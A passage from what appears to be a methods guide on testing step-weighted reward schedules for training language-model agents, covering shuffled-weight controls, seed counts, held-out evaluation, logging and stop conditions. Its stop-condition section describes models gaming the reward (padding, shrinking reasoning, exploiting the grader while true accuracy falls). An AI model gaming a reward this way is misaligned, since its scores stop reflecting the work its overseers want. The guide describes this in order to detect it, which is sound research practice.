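| Shuffled schedule | Does the order matter, or would any uneven weights do? |

Keeping the average weight the same prevents the KL penalty from confounding the comparison. The shuffled run should use one random order of the weights throughout training. Drawing a new order for each response would give every position the same weight on average, so the run would test equal weights with added noise.

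Each schedule needs several seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two schedules at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about $16s^2/d^2$ runs per schedule, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.2 points on Musique. At that value, detecting a difference of 2.7 points takes about ten or eleven runs per schedule, and detecting a difference of one point takes almost eighty. If that many runs are not feasible, the designer should use equal weights unless there is another reason to prefer the schedule.

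The designer should choose the schedule on one set of questions and report results on another, using new seeds. Otherwise the reported score includes the luck that made the schedule win. The baselines should also get the same amount of tuning. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on tuning. It trains a tool-using model on a mixture of a process reward and an outcome reward, so its weights apply to types of reward instead of positions. With a process share of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was 51.7%, 63.3%, 51.7% and 33.4%. A simpler method that scores individual steps reached 51.7%, so the mixture beat it only at 0.3. The simpler method might also have a better setting.

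During each run, the designer should log the weighted and unweighted returns, the response length and the number of steps, which can reveal padding. In tasks with several turns, the designer should also log the score of the first turn.

The weights need a new test whenever the number of steps, the model or the grader changes. Wang and colleagues singled out the first step because their agents usually finish in two or three rounds, and they don't claim that the design transfers to long research tasks. A schedule that corrects for noise also goes out of date when the grader improves.

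The last comparison is between a run that removes the weights for the final part of training and a run with the same total number of training steps that never used them. If both reach the same unweighted score, the weights gave no lasting benefit, though they may have helped the model reach a given score sooner. If removing the weights lowers the unweighted score, the model hasn't settled into a good solution for the designer's objective, and the designer should find out why before keeping the weights.

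### Results that should stop a run

The clearest reason to stop is a weighted return that keeps rising while the unweighted score falls over several evaluations. When AdaptR1 was trained on Musique, F1 rose above 0.6 between training steps 20 and 80 while the reasoning shortened from about 120 tokens to 80. After step 90, the reasoning shrank to about 60 tokens and F1 fell to about 0.45. A designer tracking only reasoning length would have thought the run was still improving. Similarly, in the multi-turn runs of *Progress-SQL* without a discount, the training reward rose while the model became worse at single attempts.

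The designer should also stop a run if the number of steps or the response length moves steadily towards a limit without any gain in accuracy, if more responses are malformed or truncated, or if the grader's scores rise while independently checked answers get worse. The designer should then go back to the last checkpoint before the decline and read some of the highest-scoring responses, which usually show what the model has learned to exploit.

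Even if every run looks healthy, the designer has reason to drop the schedule if reversed or shuffled weights do as well as the tuned ones. The same is true if the advantage over equal weights disappears with new seeds or is smaller than the spread between seeds. The designer should write down these conditions before the first run, since it is easy to find a reason to continue after one good result.
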